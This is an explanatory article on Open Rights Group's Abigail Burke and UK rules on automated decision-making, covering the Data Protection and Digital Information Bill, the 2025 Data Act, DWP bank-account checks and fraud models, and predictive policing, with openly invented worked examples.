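# Abigail Burke of Open Rights Group on automated decision-making in UK public services

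## Who is Abigail Burke, and what law was she defending?

Abigail (Abby) Burke is a technology policy specialist who spoke for Open Rights Group (ORG), a British digital rights organisation, on data protection and artificial intelligence in 2023. She mainly argued that UK public bodies already used automated systems that exposed people to error and bias, while the government was weakening the means of challenging them.

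The claim combines two statements Burke made some months apart. In March 2023, ministers reintroduced the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (the DPDI Bill), a plan to rewrite data protection law. Burke responded in Open Rights Group's *Revised Data Grab Bill an even greater threat to privacy* that the government seemed intent on "undermining our ability to have control over our data". That autumn, in the group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, a press release about the government's AI Safety Summit, she said public bodies were already using AI and automated decision-making and "exposing citizens to error and bias on a massive scale". She named no system and gave no figure in either statement, so most of the evidence for and against her claim has to come from other sources.

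Automated decision-making (ADM) means using a computer to make a decision about a person, either with no human involvement or with a human who relies on the computer's output. The two look alike to the person affected, but in 2023 the law treated them very differently.

### Career

Burke is American and graduated in economics and international affairs from the Georgia Institute of Technology in May 2021. She then took a master's degree in the social science of the internet at the Oxford Internet Institute, whose *Abby Burke* page lists her as a student from September 2021 to August 2022. According to Public First, the policy consultancy where she now works, she had also worked or interned for the US State Department, the congressman John Lewis and the Carter Center.

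Open Rights Group (ORG) gave Burke several titles in a short time. Its response to the reintroduced bill called her "policy manager", and its press release before the summit of 1 and 2 November 2023 called her "Policy Manager for Data Rights and Privacy". By December, its *End of Year Review 2023* (2023) repeated her summit quotation but called her "Programme Manager".

Between those dates she spoke at the UK Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting of government, industry and campaigners. ISOC Live's *WEBCAST JUL 11 : UK Internet Governance Forum 2023* (2023) gives the location and date as London, 11 July. UK IGF's *2023 agenda* (2023) lists her as "Policy Manager, Data Protection" on a data protection and AI panel chaired by Lord Allan, a former policy director at Facebook. The organisers framed the session around companies' use of personal information, whereas her later statement was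 about government. UK IGF (2023) put a recording of the session online. Public First describes her as the youngest speaker at that year's forum.

She was still writing for ORG the following spring. Open Rights Group's *Free expression online* page includes her post of 4 March 2024 about the media regulator Ofcom's plans for the Online Safety Act. She later moved to Public First, where she is a senior policy manager in the technology practice. By the end of 2024, James Baker was also speaking for ORG on automated decisions. Open Rights Group (2024) and its co-signatories wrote to the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, on 6 December, and Baker commented as "Platform Power Programme Manager" in the accompanying press release, Open Rights Group's *Letter to Peter Kyle*.

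### Open Rights Group

ORG is a non-profit company founded in 2005. Its paying members elect two of its directors every two years, and its *Who We Are* page lists local groups in eleven towns and cities. An unpaid council of technologists, academics and activists advises it on policy. It campaigns on privacy and free speech online, with a particular focus on migrants, racialised communities, disabled people and people on low incomes, whom it considers most exposed to surveillance and discriminatory automated decisions.

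Open Rights Group (ORG) drafts amendments for sympathetic peers and goes to court. With the3million, an organisation for EU citizens in the UK, it challenged a legal exemption that let the Home Office refuse migrants access to their own data. The Home Office used the exemption in 66% of cases, according to ORG's *Annual Report 1 November 2023 to the 31 December 2024* (2026). The Court of Appeal found the exemption unlawful in December 2023. ORG also complains to regulators. In February 2024 it filed matching complaints in Britain and France about LiveRamp, an advertising data company, hoping that a firmer French response would embarrass the British regulator. It builds tools for the public too, including one that, during the 2024 election, helped more than 1,200 people ask political parties what data they held on them.

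Several people spoke for ORG in 2023, dividing the subjects between them. In the year's review, Burke appears on the DPDI Bill, the data regulator's conduct during the pandemic and the AI summit. Mariano delli Santi, the legal and policy officer, also covered the bill, and Open Rights Group's *Data Grab Bill will set back the UK economy and rights* lists them both as contacts. Monica Horten was the policy lead on the Online Safety Bill, according to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Dr. Monica Horten* profile. Sara Alsherif spoke about migrants. Sophia Akram spoke about police use of young people's social media and data sharing under the Prevent counter-extremism programme. Burke should therefore be associated with ORG's case about data protection law in general, and much less with its detailed case about policing.

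### Article 22 and its exceptions

Burke was defending the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, which Parliament kept from EU law after Brexit. Article 22 gave people a right "not to be subject to" a decision based solely on automated processing that had legal or similarly significant effects on them. A solely automated decision has no meaningful human involvement. Refusing someone a benefit is a legal effect, and turning down a loan application online is the usual example of a similarly significant one.

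Article 22 let an organisation make such a decision only if it was necessary for a contract with the person, the person had given explicit consent, or another law authorised it. In the first two cases, the person could demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Stricter conditions applied to health data and other sensitive "special category" data.

Lawyers could read Article 22 in two ways. On the weaker reading, people had a right to object, but it protected them only if they used it. Public Law Project's *evidence submission on the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (No. 2)* (2023) took the stronger reading, that Article 22 was a prohibition, so an organisation needed one of the exceptions before it switched the system on, even if nobody complained. Public Law Project is a legal charity that challenges unlawful decisions by the state. Its reading puts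 the burden on the organisation, as campaigners want.

ORG's summary of the right, in the press release with Baker's comment, leaves out the exceptions. This makes the old law sound stronger than it was, particularly for public services. A government department seldom has a contract with the people it makes decisions about, and their consent means little if refusing would leave them without an income. But a department can often rely on a statute, and if no existing statute applies, ministers can ask Parliament to pass one.

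Section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018 set the terms on which public bodies could use that last exception. The organisation had to tell the person in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that it had made the decision solely by automated means. The person then had one month to ask it to reconsider, or to take a new decision that was not solely automated. The organisation had to consider the request and any relevant information the person provided, then report the outcome in writing, normally within another month. The old law therefore allowed public bodies to make solely automated decisions if they had a lawful basis, notified the person and reconsidered on request.

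(Articles 22A to 22D have since replaced Article 22, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. ICO's *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement* confirms that the Act's data protection provisions are now in force.)

### One claim, decided twice

An invented case shows where the law drew the line. Dawn claims Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Most people with savings above £16,000 cannot get it. Dawn declares £9,000 in savings. A matching program finds another account, holding £8,500, under the same name and date of birth. The account belongs to a different woman, but the program adds the two sums, which puts Dawn over the limit.

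Suppose first that the program rejects the claim overnight and sends the letter itself. Nobody at the DWP has looked at the file, and the refusal has a legal effect, so Article 22 applies. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 can authorise this, because it allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. Section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018 entitles Dawn to a notice that a computer alone made the decision, and to a decision by a person if she asks within a month. She sends proof that the second account is not hers, and an official awards the benefit.

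Now suppose the program only attaches a warning, "high risk: undeclared savings", and passes the file to an official. The official reads the file, believes the warning and refuses the claim. Dawn has lost the same money because of the same mistake. But a person made the decision, so Article 22 does not apply, and section 14 gives her neither a notice about the program nor a right to have the case looked at again.

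In both versions, benefits law still lets Dawn ask the DWP to reconsider and then appeal to an independent tribunal. If the letter states the savings figure, she may work out the error herself. A vaguer warning, such as a risk score that a program calculates from her postcode and claims history, would be harder to correct, because she could win or lose an appeal without ever learning that the score existed.

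Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so whether it applies here depends on how much the official really did, which Dawn cannot see. A decision still counts as solely automated if the official approves every refusal without reading the file, because that adds nothing meaningful. It falls outside Article 22 if the official checks the bank records and is free to disagree.

The Home Office's visa streaming tool shows how blurred this gets in practice. The tool sorted visa applicants into red, amber and green, partly by nationality, and officials then decided each application. Public Law Project reports that officials in Sheffield had a daily target of 55 green applications or 18 red ones, which allowed about three times as long for each red one. In Croydon in 2019, officials refused 45% of red applications and 0.5% of green ones. Public Law Project also found that the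 Home Office's own guidance indicated that officials treated the colour as a default assessment of the applicant's risk. This is stronger evidence that officials deferred to the tool than the gap in refusal rates, which an accurate tool would produce even if they did not defer to it.

The Home Office suspended the tool in August 2020, after the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal campaign group Foxglove began a court challenge arguing that it discriminated by nationality. The specific protections of Article 22 did not cover risk scores used to support decisions, but discrimination law, the ordinary rules of public law and the rest of the UK GDPR did.

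In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. UK courts may take account of that ruling but need not follow it.

This leaves an awkward gap in Burke's position. The error and bias she complained of can arise in either version of Dawn's case, but the article under threat protected people in only one. Campaigners knew this, and keeping the existing law was the minimum they wanted. In May 2023, Public Law Project asked for safeguards wherever ADM plays a significant role, even with human review. At ORG, delli Santi (2025) made the same request in *Briefing*, a paper for MPs that recommended extending Article 22 rights to partly automated decisions.

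### Finding out, and complaining

For someone in Dawn's second situation, the most useful right was to make a subject access request, which asks an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. It is free, and the organisation normally has a month to answer. A risk score attached to a named person is personal data, so a request can reveal it. However, a department may withhold material if releasing it would prejudice the prevention or detection of crime, which is an obvious argument for it to make about a fraud score.

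Subject access requests turn up things that people could not have learned otherwise. Public Law Project cites the case of a man named Catt, who used one to discover that the police were unlawfully keeping records of the protests he had attended. He took the UK to the European Court of Human Rights. The Court of Appeal has also held that an organisation must answer a request even if the person is using it to gather material for a lawsuit. However, people have to suspect something before they make a request.

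If an organisation refuses a request or otherwise breaks the rules, the person can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator in this period. The ICO can investigate the organisation, order it to comply, reprimand it or fine it, but cannot award Dawn her benefit. The ICO's caseload is heavy. The law firm Sidley says it handled about 33,750 data protection complaints in the year to March 2023, down from 36,343 the year before.

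ORG thought the ICO was too lenient with government. In May 2023, its report on the pandemic found that the ICO had repeatedly failed to act on clear breaches by the state, preferring the role of a "critical friend". Burke, speaking for ORG about the report, blamed "negligent data governance" for the continued sharing of public health data with companies such as Palantir, an American data analytics firm. A second ORG report, in November 2024, found that the ICO had barely fined any public bodies, even where data breaches had caused people real harm. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, had announced in June 2022 that he would fine public bodies less and reprimand them more, because fines come out of the budget for services that the victims use. His argument about fines is fair, but a reprimand may not be enough to make a department change a system it wants to keep.

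## What did she object to in the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill?

Burke made her fullest recorded case against the DPDI Bill to the Guardian in August 2023. Trade publications reproduced it, including Decision Marketing in *Data reforms under fresh fire for favouring big business*. She said the bill would make it "very difficult to understand when and how automated decision-making is being used" in important decisions about people's lives, and would weaken their ability to challenge them. She also worried that organisations could refuse more subject access requests. In her view, the government was "choosing big business and shady technology companies over the interests of everyday people".

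A government spokesperson called her claims "misleading and in several cases factually inaccurate" but, in Decision Marketing's report, did not identify the inaccuracies. The spokesperson promised clearer rules for companies, stronger enforcement powers for the regulator and a new right to complain directly to an organisation.

Burke opposed the bill even before it returned to Parliament. On 7 March 2023, 26 civil society groups wrote to the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asking her to drop it. In Open Rights Group's *26 civil society groups call on government to stop the Data Grab Bill*, Burke called the bill "a power grab by the government" and said ministers should start again from the protections in the GDPR. Donelan introduced the new version the next day.

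### The bill's passage

The government introduced the bill on 18 July 2022. It postponed the first debate that September, when Liz Truss became Conservative leader, then withdrew the bill on 8 March 2023 and replaced it with a largely unchanged "No. 2" version. Donelan said the new version would boost the economy by £4.7 billion over ten years. *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse and Conway, 2023), records that a committee of MPs examined the new bill in May and accepted none of Labour's amendments. The bill cleared the Commons on 29 November 2023 and reached the Lords a week later.

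Clause numbers here refer to the March 2023 version of the bill. By November, the test for refusing requests had moved from clause 7 to clause 8, and the rules on automated decisions had moved from clause 11 to clause 12.

### Refusing access requests

Under the existing law, an organisation could refuse or charge for a subject access request only if the request was "manifestly unfounded or excessive". Clause 7 changed this to "vexatious or excessive". In its evidence to the committee, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*, Open Rights Group (ORG) predicted that organisations would label awkward requests vexatious. It objected in particular that they could count repetition against the person asking. ORG accused Uber of giving its drivers circular answers to their requests, and a driver who asks again after a useless answer can easily look repetitive.

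Sir John Whittingdale, the data minister, replied that the new wording was clearer and that organisations could already take their resources into account when refusing requests. The Information Commissioner, John Edwards, was also unconcerned. In Hansard's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2023), the official parliamentary record, he told MPs that "vexatious", a word already used in freedom of information law, had "a considerable provenance and jurisprudence". This reasonably answers the complaint that the word was vague. But it does not show that the new test would have been as hard to meet as the old one, and people asking for their own files arguably deserve more patience than people asking for official documents.

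Burke's prediction of more refusals is plausible but untested, because the new wording never became law. She said access requests matter because workers use them to find out what employers do with their data, and because requests to the police have shown people how the police share their data.

Clauses 39 and 40 of the bill also allowed the ICO to dismiss a complaint about a refusal if the person had not first complained to the organisation itself. The government presented this as a new right, but ORG saw it as an extra stage before anyone independent looked at the problem. Another change let organisations restart the one-month time limit by asking for more information. ORG estimated that, with both changes, complaints could routinely take 20 months or longer.

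### Automated decisions

Clause 11 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Organisations would no longer need one of Article 22's three exceptions to make a significant decision solely by computer. They could generally do so if they gave the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Two restrictions remained. If the decision relied even partly on special category data, such as health records, the organisation still needed either explicit consent or both legal authority and a substantial public interest. It also could not rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new ground in clause 5 that covered purposes such as detecting crime and responding to emergencies. In its evidence, ORG mentioned only the first restriction.

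The government argued that the old rules were too complicated. In its human rights memorandum, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*, it said the reform would simplify them by applying one set of safeguards to every significant automated decision. The argument has some merit, since clause 11 settled whether Article 22 was a prohibition, though in the way campaigners feared. The government also accepted in the memorandum that the changes might increase the number of automated decisions, and that AI systems can reproduce and amplify discrimination.

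But the bill did much less to clarify which decisions counted as automated. It defined a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" and required organisations to consider how far profiling had produced the result, but it did not define "meaningful". Stephanie Peacock, who led for Labour on the committee, wanted a statutory code with examples of real review and of rubber-stamping. Hansard's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2023) records that Whittingdale preferred ordinary ICO guidance, because what counted as meaningful depended heavily on context and guidance was easier to update. That is reasonable for a regulator, but it left officials reviewing computer-generated refusals no clearer about how much checking was enough.

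Clause 11 also let ministers make regulations defining meaningful human involvement and significant effects. Whittingdale pointed out that they would have to consult the Information Commissioner and win a vote in Parliament, but Parliament can normally only approve or reject such regulations, not amend them. Peacock objected to one minister controlling definitions on which all the safeguards depended. Her concern was justified, because a minister could exempt a system without changing the safeguards, by declaring that a brief glance by an official was meaningful involvement.

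### Did the bill remove a right?

Burke told the Guardian that the bill "reduces some of the safeguards" and the means of complaint. ORG repeatedly made a stronger claim. In its evidence, it said clause 11 would remove the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, except where they used sensitive data. In *Data Bill Will Set Back UK Economy and Rights* (November 2023), ORG described the loss as "the right to say no", but conceded that people would keep a right of appeal. It thought the appeal would be of little use to people without the access or resources to examine how an AI system worked.

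Sinclair and Solomon (2023) of Public Law Project wrote in *Evidence submission on data protection and digital information bill no 2* that the bill reversed the presumption against automating significant decisions. Previously, an organisation had to show that an exception allowed it to automate such a decision. Under the bill, it could go ahead unless a restriction applied, and the person's protection began only after the decision was made.

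Clause 11 would have weakened people's protection against automated decisions by private companies. Suppose a supermarket wanted software to reject job applicants with no human review. Under Article 22, it had to show that this was necessary for a contract or get each applicant's explicit consent. Clause 11 would have let it rely on its own "legitimate interests" instead, after weighing them against the applicants'. Applicants could have disputed a rejection, but they could no longer have insisted that the supermarket meet the stricter test first.

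ORG's claim is weaker for public services, because people already had no right to refuse automation where a statute authorised the decision. In its memorandum, the government predicted that most of the extra automation would come from private organisations, because public bodies would generally rely on the grounds Article 22 already allowed. This supports Burke's complaint that the bill favoured business, but it was only a prediction, and nothing in clause 11 required public bodies to keep relying on those grounds. A council that wanted to automate ordinary decisions would no longer need a law authorising them, as long as it offered the safeguards.

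Policing was the clearest case of the state gaining power. Police forces had to tell people whenever they made a solely automated decision about them. According to the memorandum, this limited the technology's usefulness because it could tip off suspects. The bill allowed a force to withhold the information in such cases if a person reviewed the decision afterwards. Forces rarely made solely automated decisions at the time, but the change made these decisions harder to detect, as Burke told the Guardian the bill would.

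### Dawn's refusal under the old and new rules

In the first version of Dawn's case, the DWP's program credits her with another woman's savings and refuses her claim by itself. Under the old rules, the Social Security Act 1998 already authorised automated decisions like this, but the DWP had to notify her in writing. She had one month to make her request, and the DWP normally had one month to reply.

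Under the new rules, the DWP can still automate the refusal. Dawn is entitled to information about the decision. She can send proof that the second account is not hers, ask for a person to intervene, and contest the result. She also keeps her separate rights under benefits law to a reconsideration and an independent appeal.

The claimant mostly loses certainty about timing. The new safeguards set no fixed deadline for the DWP's reply, although they do not limit her to a month either. They are also vaguer about notifying her of a decision. During the committee debate, the SNP's Carol Monaghan quoted the bill's explanatory notes, which said only that the safeguards "may include" notifying people after a decision, "where appropriate". Whittingdale assured her that people would get the information as soon as practicable. That wording does not appear in the safeguards Parliament eventually enacted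 in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, though ministers can add timing rules by regulation.

If Dawn's claim also depends on her health, the stricter rule for special category data applies. That rule would probably not stop the DWP, which could again cite the 1998 Act as its legal authority but would have to show a substantial public interest.

In the second version of Dawn's case, an official refuses the claim after trusting a computer's warning. Article 22 did not cover that decision, and the replacement covers it only if the official's involvement was not meaningful. The duty to consider profiling gives Dawn a slightly better argument that the involvement was not meaningful, but ministers could make regulations that defeat that argument.

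The bill changed fairly little for automated benefit refusals, although they sound like the ideal example for ORG's campaign.

### The A-level grades

ORG's briefing for MPs in April 2023 cited A-level grading as an example of an unfair decision that the bill would make harder to challenge. In August 2020, with exams cancelled because of the pandemic, the exam regulator Ofqual used a statistical model to set grades in England. The model relied mainly on teachers' pupil rankings and each school's past results. It lowered about four in ten of the grades teachers had proposed, and the government abandoned it within days.

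The Ofqual grading is good evidence that an automated system can hurt many people at once, but poor evidence about the bill. Ofqual maintained that the grading was not solely automated, because teachers and exam board staff took part, and no court decided whether it was right. If Ofqual was right, Article 22 did not protect the pupils, so the bill would not have removed any protection from them. If Ofqual was wrong, the pupils would still have had a right to contest their grades under clause 11. Public protest and the threat of legal action got the grades changed before anyone had to test Article 22. The example better supports ORG's other request, that the law should also cover partly automated decisions.

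Monaghan used the A-level grades to make a different point, that systems increasingly judge people on data about others. Peacock had proposed amendments to protect these "decision subjects". She gave the example of an algorithm that chooses police patrol routes from data about some of a neighbourhood's residents, which affects everyone who lives there. Whittingdale answered that anyone a system could identify was already a "data subject" with rights. His answer works for the A-level pupils, since the model used their own rankings, but works badly for the neighbourhood, where the algorithm may not identify most of the people it affects. The committee rejected the first of the amendments by ten votes to seven.

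### The regulator's independence

Burke also accused the government of politicising the ICO. Clause 28 let ministers issue a statement of strategic priorities, which the regulator had to take into account and respond to in writing. Clause 31 required the minister's approval before the ICO's codes of practice could go to Parliament. ORG objected that ministers would be steering the body that oversees the government's own use of data.

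Edwards told the committee that his office could still investigate and find a breach even if the minister read the law differently. The bill therefore did not let ministers overturn a ruling, but it would have given them influence earlier on, over which problems the regulator looked at and what it told organisations to do in its codes. According to Open Rights Group, the European Commission said the changes to the ICO and the new ministerial powers "raise questions" about the level of protection for personal data. Burke used a campaigner's word, "politicises", to describe something that was in the bill.

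### From the bill to the 2025 Act

Rishi Sunak called a general election in May 2024, and Parliament dropped the bill in the last days before dissolution. Labour won the election and published its own Data (Use and Access) Bill that October. In *Data Use and Access Bill*, Open Rights Group welcomed Labour's decisions to abandon the "vexatious" test, the narrower definition of personal data and the ministerial statement of priorities for the regulator, and to keep various accountability duties that the Conservatives had wanted to remove.

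However, Labour kept the automated decision rules as clause 80 of its Data (Use and Access) Bill, although its MPs had tried to amend almost identical rules in 2023. In Open Rights Group's *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public from AI harms*, Mariano delli Santi said the bill gave organisations "more powers to use automated decisions". Like ORG, Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* criticised the clause for removing an existing right for all decisions except those using special category data.

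The December 2024 joint letter to Peter Kyle did not save Article 22. The bill became law in June 2025 as the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and section 80 contains the new rules. In Open Rights Group's *Dangerous Data Bill Affects Us All, Not Just Creative Industries*, James Baker complained that the government had "made it easier for Big Tech to make automated decisions about us".

ORG had warned in 2023 that ministers could exempt automated decisions from the safeguards. The Act lets ministers add to the safeguards or rule that a particular measure does not satisfy them, but they cannot use that power to amend the basic list in Article 22C. Ministers also kept the power to define meaningful human involvement, and how they define it can take a decision outside the safeguards altogether. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* suggested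 that a government could use this power to waive restrictions on new systems that a human cannot practicably influence.

The Act, whose rules on automated decisions are now in force, also turns the ICO into a commission (Rijo, 2026, *Data (Use and Access) Act*). The government has since asked for evidence on how data law should deal with AI. Privacy International, another campaign group, replied in September 2026 with *PI’s response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, which covers what works in the current framework and what needs improving.

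## Why did Open Rights Group oppose algorithms in welfare and policing?

Burke's colleagues at ORG made the detailed case, with Mariano delli Santi and Alexander Dolphin addressing welfare and Sara Chitseko speaking about policing. Burke is not known to have commented publicly on bank checks for benefit claimants, the DWP's fraud models or predictive policing, though her remark before the AI summit about "error and bias" was broad enough to cover all three.

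In both welfare and policing, officials mostly use algorithms to select whom to look at, then decide for themselves what happens next. This matches the second version of Dawn's case, which Article 22 did not cover.

### The bank account power of November 2023

In late November 2023, the government added a power to the DPDI Bill that let the DWP search bank accounts for benefit errors. The DWP could already demand a claimant's details from a bank, but only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect that person of a benefit offence. The new power did not require any suspicion.

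The DWP would give a bank criteria for matching accounts, such as receiving Universal Credit and holding more than £16,000. The bank would search accounts that receive benefits, and any linked accounts, and send the DWP details of those that matched. Officials would then look into the claims behind them. According to Disability Talk's *WILL THE ‘DWP’ BE ALLOWED TO LOOK INTO YOUR BANK ACCOUNT?* (2024), the government wanted to find people with savings above the limit and people who had claimed from abroad for more than four weeks.

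The bill allowed much wider searches than that. In *Government powers overdrawn*, a post for ORG, Dolphin (2023) wrote that the power extended from Universal Credit to child benefit and pensions. He cited the Labour MP Stephen Timms, who had told Parliament that it covered the 12.6 million people receiving the state pension. The state pension has no savings limit, so a search for excess savings could never show that the DWP had overpaid it.

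In Open Rights Group's *DPDI Bill*, delli Santi warned that vulnerable people could face false accusations of fraud and lose their benefits. He pointed to the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of fraud and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. ORG also feared that money sent to relatives abroad would look suspicious, and that constant checks would deter migrants and refugees from claiming benefits they were entitled to. Dolphin cited Australia, where an automated debt scheme wrongly accused 400,000 claimants of misreporting their income.

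These scandals show how much harm a benefits authority can do when it trusts its data too readily, but they are only loosely comparable to the British case. The Australian scheme automated accusations, whereas officials would use the British power to decide where to look. Dolphin made a stronger argument when he connected the power to the rest of the bill. The government wanted more data about claimants while making it easier for organisations to refuse people's requests to see their own data, so a claimant might struggle to find the mistake behind an investigation.

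Others thought the power was too broad to be lawful. Big Brother Watch (2024), a civil liberties group, obtained advice from barristers that it would probably breach the right to private life because it gave the government very wide discretion without key safeguards. Disability Talk reported that the ICO also thought the drafting was too loose to protect people from "arbitrary interference". The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the equality regulator, questioned whether the checks were proportionate and raised concerns about their effect on disabled people.

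Alison Garnham, who ran the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), objected on principle. She told Computer Weekly that claimants had an interest in accurate payments but should not have less privacy than everyone else "simply because they are on benefits".

### The government's case

The DWP can check most claimants' wages against tax records, but it relies on claimants to report their savings and time abroad. According to its factsheet for Labour's 2025 version of the power, the DWP overpaid £6.46 billion of Universal Credit in 2023–24, or 12.4% of what it spent on the benefit. Savings accounted for about £1.02 billion of this and time abroad for £250 million.

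Adding two smaller benefits, Pension Credit and Employment and Support Allowance, brings the losses from savings and time abroad to about £1.74 billion, a little under a quarter of all overpayments on the three benefits. The DWP expected bank checks to find 50,000 to 100,000 overpayments a year and save about £500 million a year once fully running. That is less than a third of the losses from those two causes, but still a serious sum. Claimants can benefit too, because they normally have to repay overpayments, and catching a mistake early leaves them with a smaller debt.

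### How false matches arise

Even an accurate search can flag many people who have broken no rule. In an invented example, banks search 8 million accounts, of which 2% (160,000) break the savings rules. The search finds 90% of these (144,000), but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 7.84 million accounts (78,400). The banks therefore report 222,400 accounts to the DWP, and about 35% of those reports are wrong.

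The share of reports that are wrong depends heavily on how common rule-breaking is. If only 0.5% of the accounts broke the rules, about 69% of the same search's reports would be wrong. If 2% broke the rules and the DWP could reduce the wrong flags from 1% of innocent accounts to 0.1%, only about 5% would be wrong. The choice of criteria therefore matters a great deal, and claimants would learn very little from a promise that the search is "99% accurate".

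A false match can also occur when the program works correctly, because the bank may accurately report the balance of a claimant who is entitled to the benefit. Some compensation payments, for example, do not count towards the savings limit. *Benefits and banks*, Sullivan's August 2026 article for CPAG, gives two more examples: money held in trust for someone else, and wages that count as savings only after the period they cover. Banks will also flag some landlords and relatives who receive a benefit on a claimant's behalf.

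Dawn's problem was another woman's account under the same name and date of birth. That should be less likely here because the bank starts from the account that receives the benefit and adds only accounts held by the same customer.

### What Parliament enacted in 2025

The power fell with the DPDI Bill in May 2024. Labour revived it in a narrower form in the *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025*, which became law on 2 December 2025. It now covers only Universal Credit, Pension Credit and Employment and Support Allowance. Ministers can add other benefits, except the state pension, if both Houses of Parliament agree. This addresses ORG's complaint about the 12.6 million pensioners, except those who also receive Pension Credit. The ICO welcomed the decision to name the benefits in the bill, but wanted the government to review the list regularly.

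The DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026) explains the limits on each request. The DWP cannot give a bank any claimant's name. A bank can return account details, the holder's name and date of birth, and how the account met the criteria. It must not send transaction lists or sensitive data, such as health information, and the DWP can penalise it if it does. A senior civil servant must approve each request as necessary and proportionate.

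These limits address much of ORG's worry about money sent to relatives, since the DWP will not see the payments. But Sullivan thinks banks could probably still report which country a customer used an account in, because that helps show time spent abroad.

Officials must also consider the other relevant information the DWP holds before they suspend or change a benefit. The DWP promises that its staff will always make these decisions. Big Brother Watch and the legal reform charity JUSTICE (2025) described a late amendment intended to guarantee this by preventing full automation. Having staff make the decisions is a real protection against an Australian-style scheme, but it also means that the special rights over solely automated decisions will rarely apply.

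Sullivan points out that the Act does not require officials to contact a claimant before suspending payments. A claimant can appeal against a decision to end a benefit, but not against a suspension, and CPAG regularly hears of suspensions that last a long time. The government replied that the power only gathers information, so the DWP's existing practices, which include considering hardship, were enough. That reply is less reassuring because CPAG was complaining about those same practices.

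An independent reviewer will report to Parliament every year and must consider whether the DWP and the banks followed the rules and whether the checks found incorrect payments. A Lords amendment described by Big Brother Watch and JUSTICE sought to make the reviewer also consider unintended harm to claimants, but the DWP's code lets the reviewer decide whether to look at anything beyond compliance and effectiveness. According to Sullivan, the review will not assess the DWP's ordinary processes for suspending and changing benefits. The reviewer could therefore find that the checks work well but miss the harm done afterwards.

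Claimants may also never learn that a bank flagged them. The DWP will tell people what information led it to contact them, but will not notify everyone whose details it receives. Claimants can still make a subject access request to the DWP or their bank. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, found that the DWP had not fully explained how it would use its powers "in a way that supports public trust" (quoted in Citizens Advice Scotland, 2026).

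The checks have begun. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister confirmed on 2 November that the DWP had issued its first notice in a trial with a small number of institutions. She would not name the bank or the benefits, saying this could help fraudsters and harm the banks' commercial interests. She expected the checks eventually to cover nearly all claimants of the three benefits. That will not require many banks. Sherlock, a DWP minister in the Lords, told a fellow peer that 15 large banks receive 97% of the payments.

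### The DWP's own fraud models

The bank checks are too new to have a track record, but the DWP has used algorithms to select claims for review for several years. One system flagged claims for Housing Benefit, which helps people pay their rent, and local councils then reviewed them. The Guardian reported in June 2024 that about 200,000 of the claims flagged over three years, roughly two thirds, were legitimate. Big Brother Watch had obtained the figures through freedom of information requests.

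Each wrong flag could mean an intrusive review for someone who had claimed correctly, although a flag did not stop anyone's benefit by itself. A system that is right a third of the time may still do better than choosing claims at random. These figures are good evidence of large-scale error, but they do not show bias because they do not compare one group of claimants with another.

The evidence of bias comes from a different system. New Universal Credit claimants can ask for an advance, a loan to cover the wait for their first payment. The DWP uses a machine learning model, a program that finds patterns in past cases, to score these requests for fraud risk and pass the riskiest to officials. The model profiled around one million people in a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*.

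In fairness analyses, the DWP compared the model's results for different groups of claimants and found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly reported in July 2025 that Big Brother Watch, using internal DWP documents, described the bias as consistent and statistically significant.

A "statistically significant" disparity is one that is unlikely to be due to chance. With almost a million cases a year, even a small disparity can be statistically significant, so the term is not a measure of how much worse a disabled or foreign claimant fares. The model could flag one group more often because of a real difference in fraud, but it is harder to defend wrongly flagging one group more often. The DWP would have to publish those error rates in full for outsiders to judge the model properly.

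The DWP usually defends its tools by saying that a person always makes the final decision. The Information Commissioner, John Edwards, lent this some support in October 2023, when he told the Guardian that his office had looked at the DWP's tools and the AI that councils use for benefits. He said it had found that both were used responsibly, with enough human involvement to avoid the risk of harm.

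This is the best evidence against Burke's summit claim, since Edwards had investigated and she had named no system. But he spoke before the Housing Benefit figures and the disparities in the advances model became public. His reason also addresses only part of the problem. An official can stop a wrong flag from leading to a wrong refusal, but the claimant still has to go through the check. If the model wrongly flags some groups more often, those groups go through more unnecessary checks.

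### Forecasts about places and scores for people

Predictive policing uses data and algorithms to estimate where crime will happen or who will commit it. Statewatch, which monitors state power and civil liberties in Europe, distinguishes systems that forecast crime by place from those that score individuals. A police force might use the forecasts to plan patrols and the scores to decide whom to watch or visit.

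Amnesty International found in February 2025 that at least 33 UK police forces had used such tools, Computer Weekly reported. Thirty-two had used forecasts about places and 11 had used scores for people.

People can make a subject access request for a score about themselves, but that right is little help against a forecast about their street. Stephanie Peacock tried to close this gap with her amendments on "decision subjects".

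Amnesty's main argument against place forecasts was that each forecast skews the police records used to make the next one. In another invented example, people on two estates carry illegal drugs equally often, but the police have patrolled the first estate twice as heavily, so they have recorded 200 drug offences there and 100 on the second. A program trained on these records rates the first estate as twice as risky. The police then send more patrols there, which find more drugs, and the next forecast rates the estate as riskier still, even though nobody on either estate has changed their behaviour.

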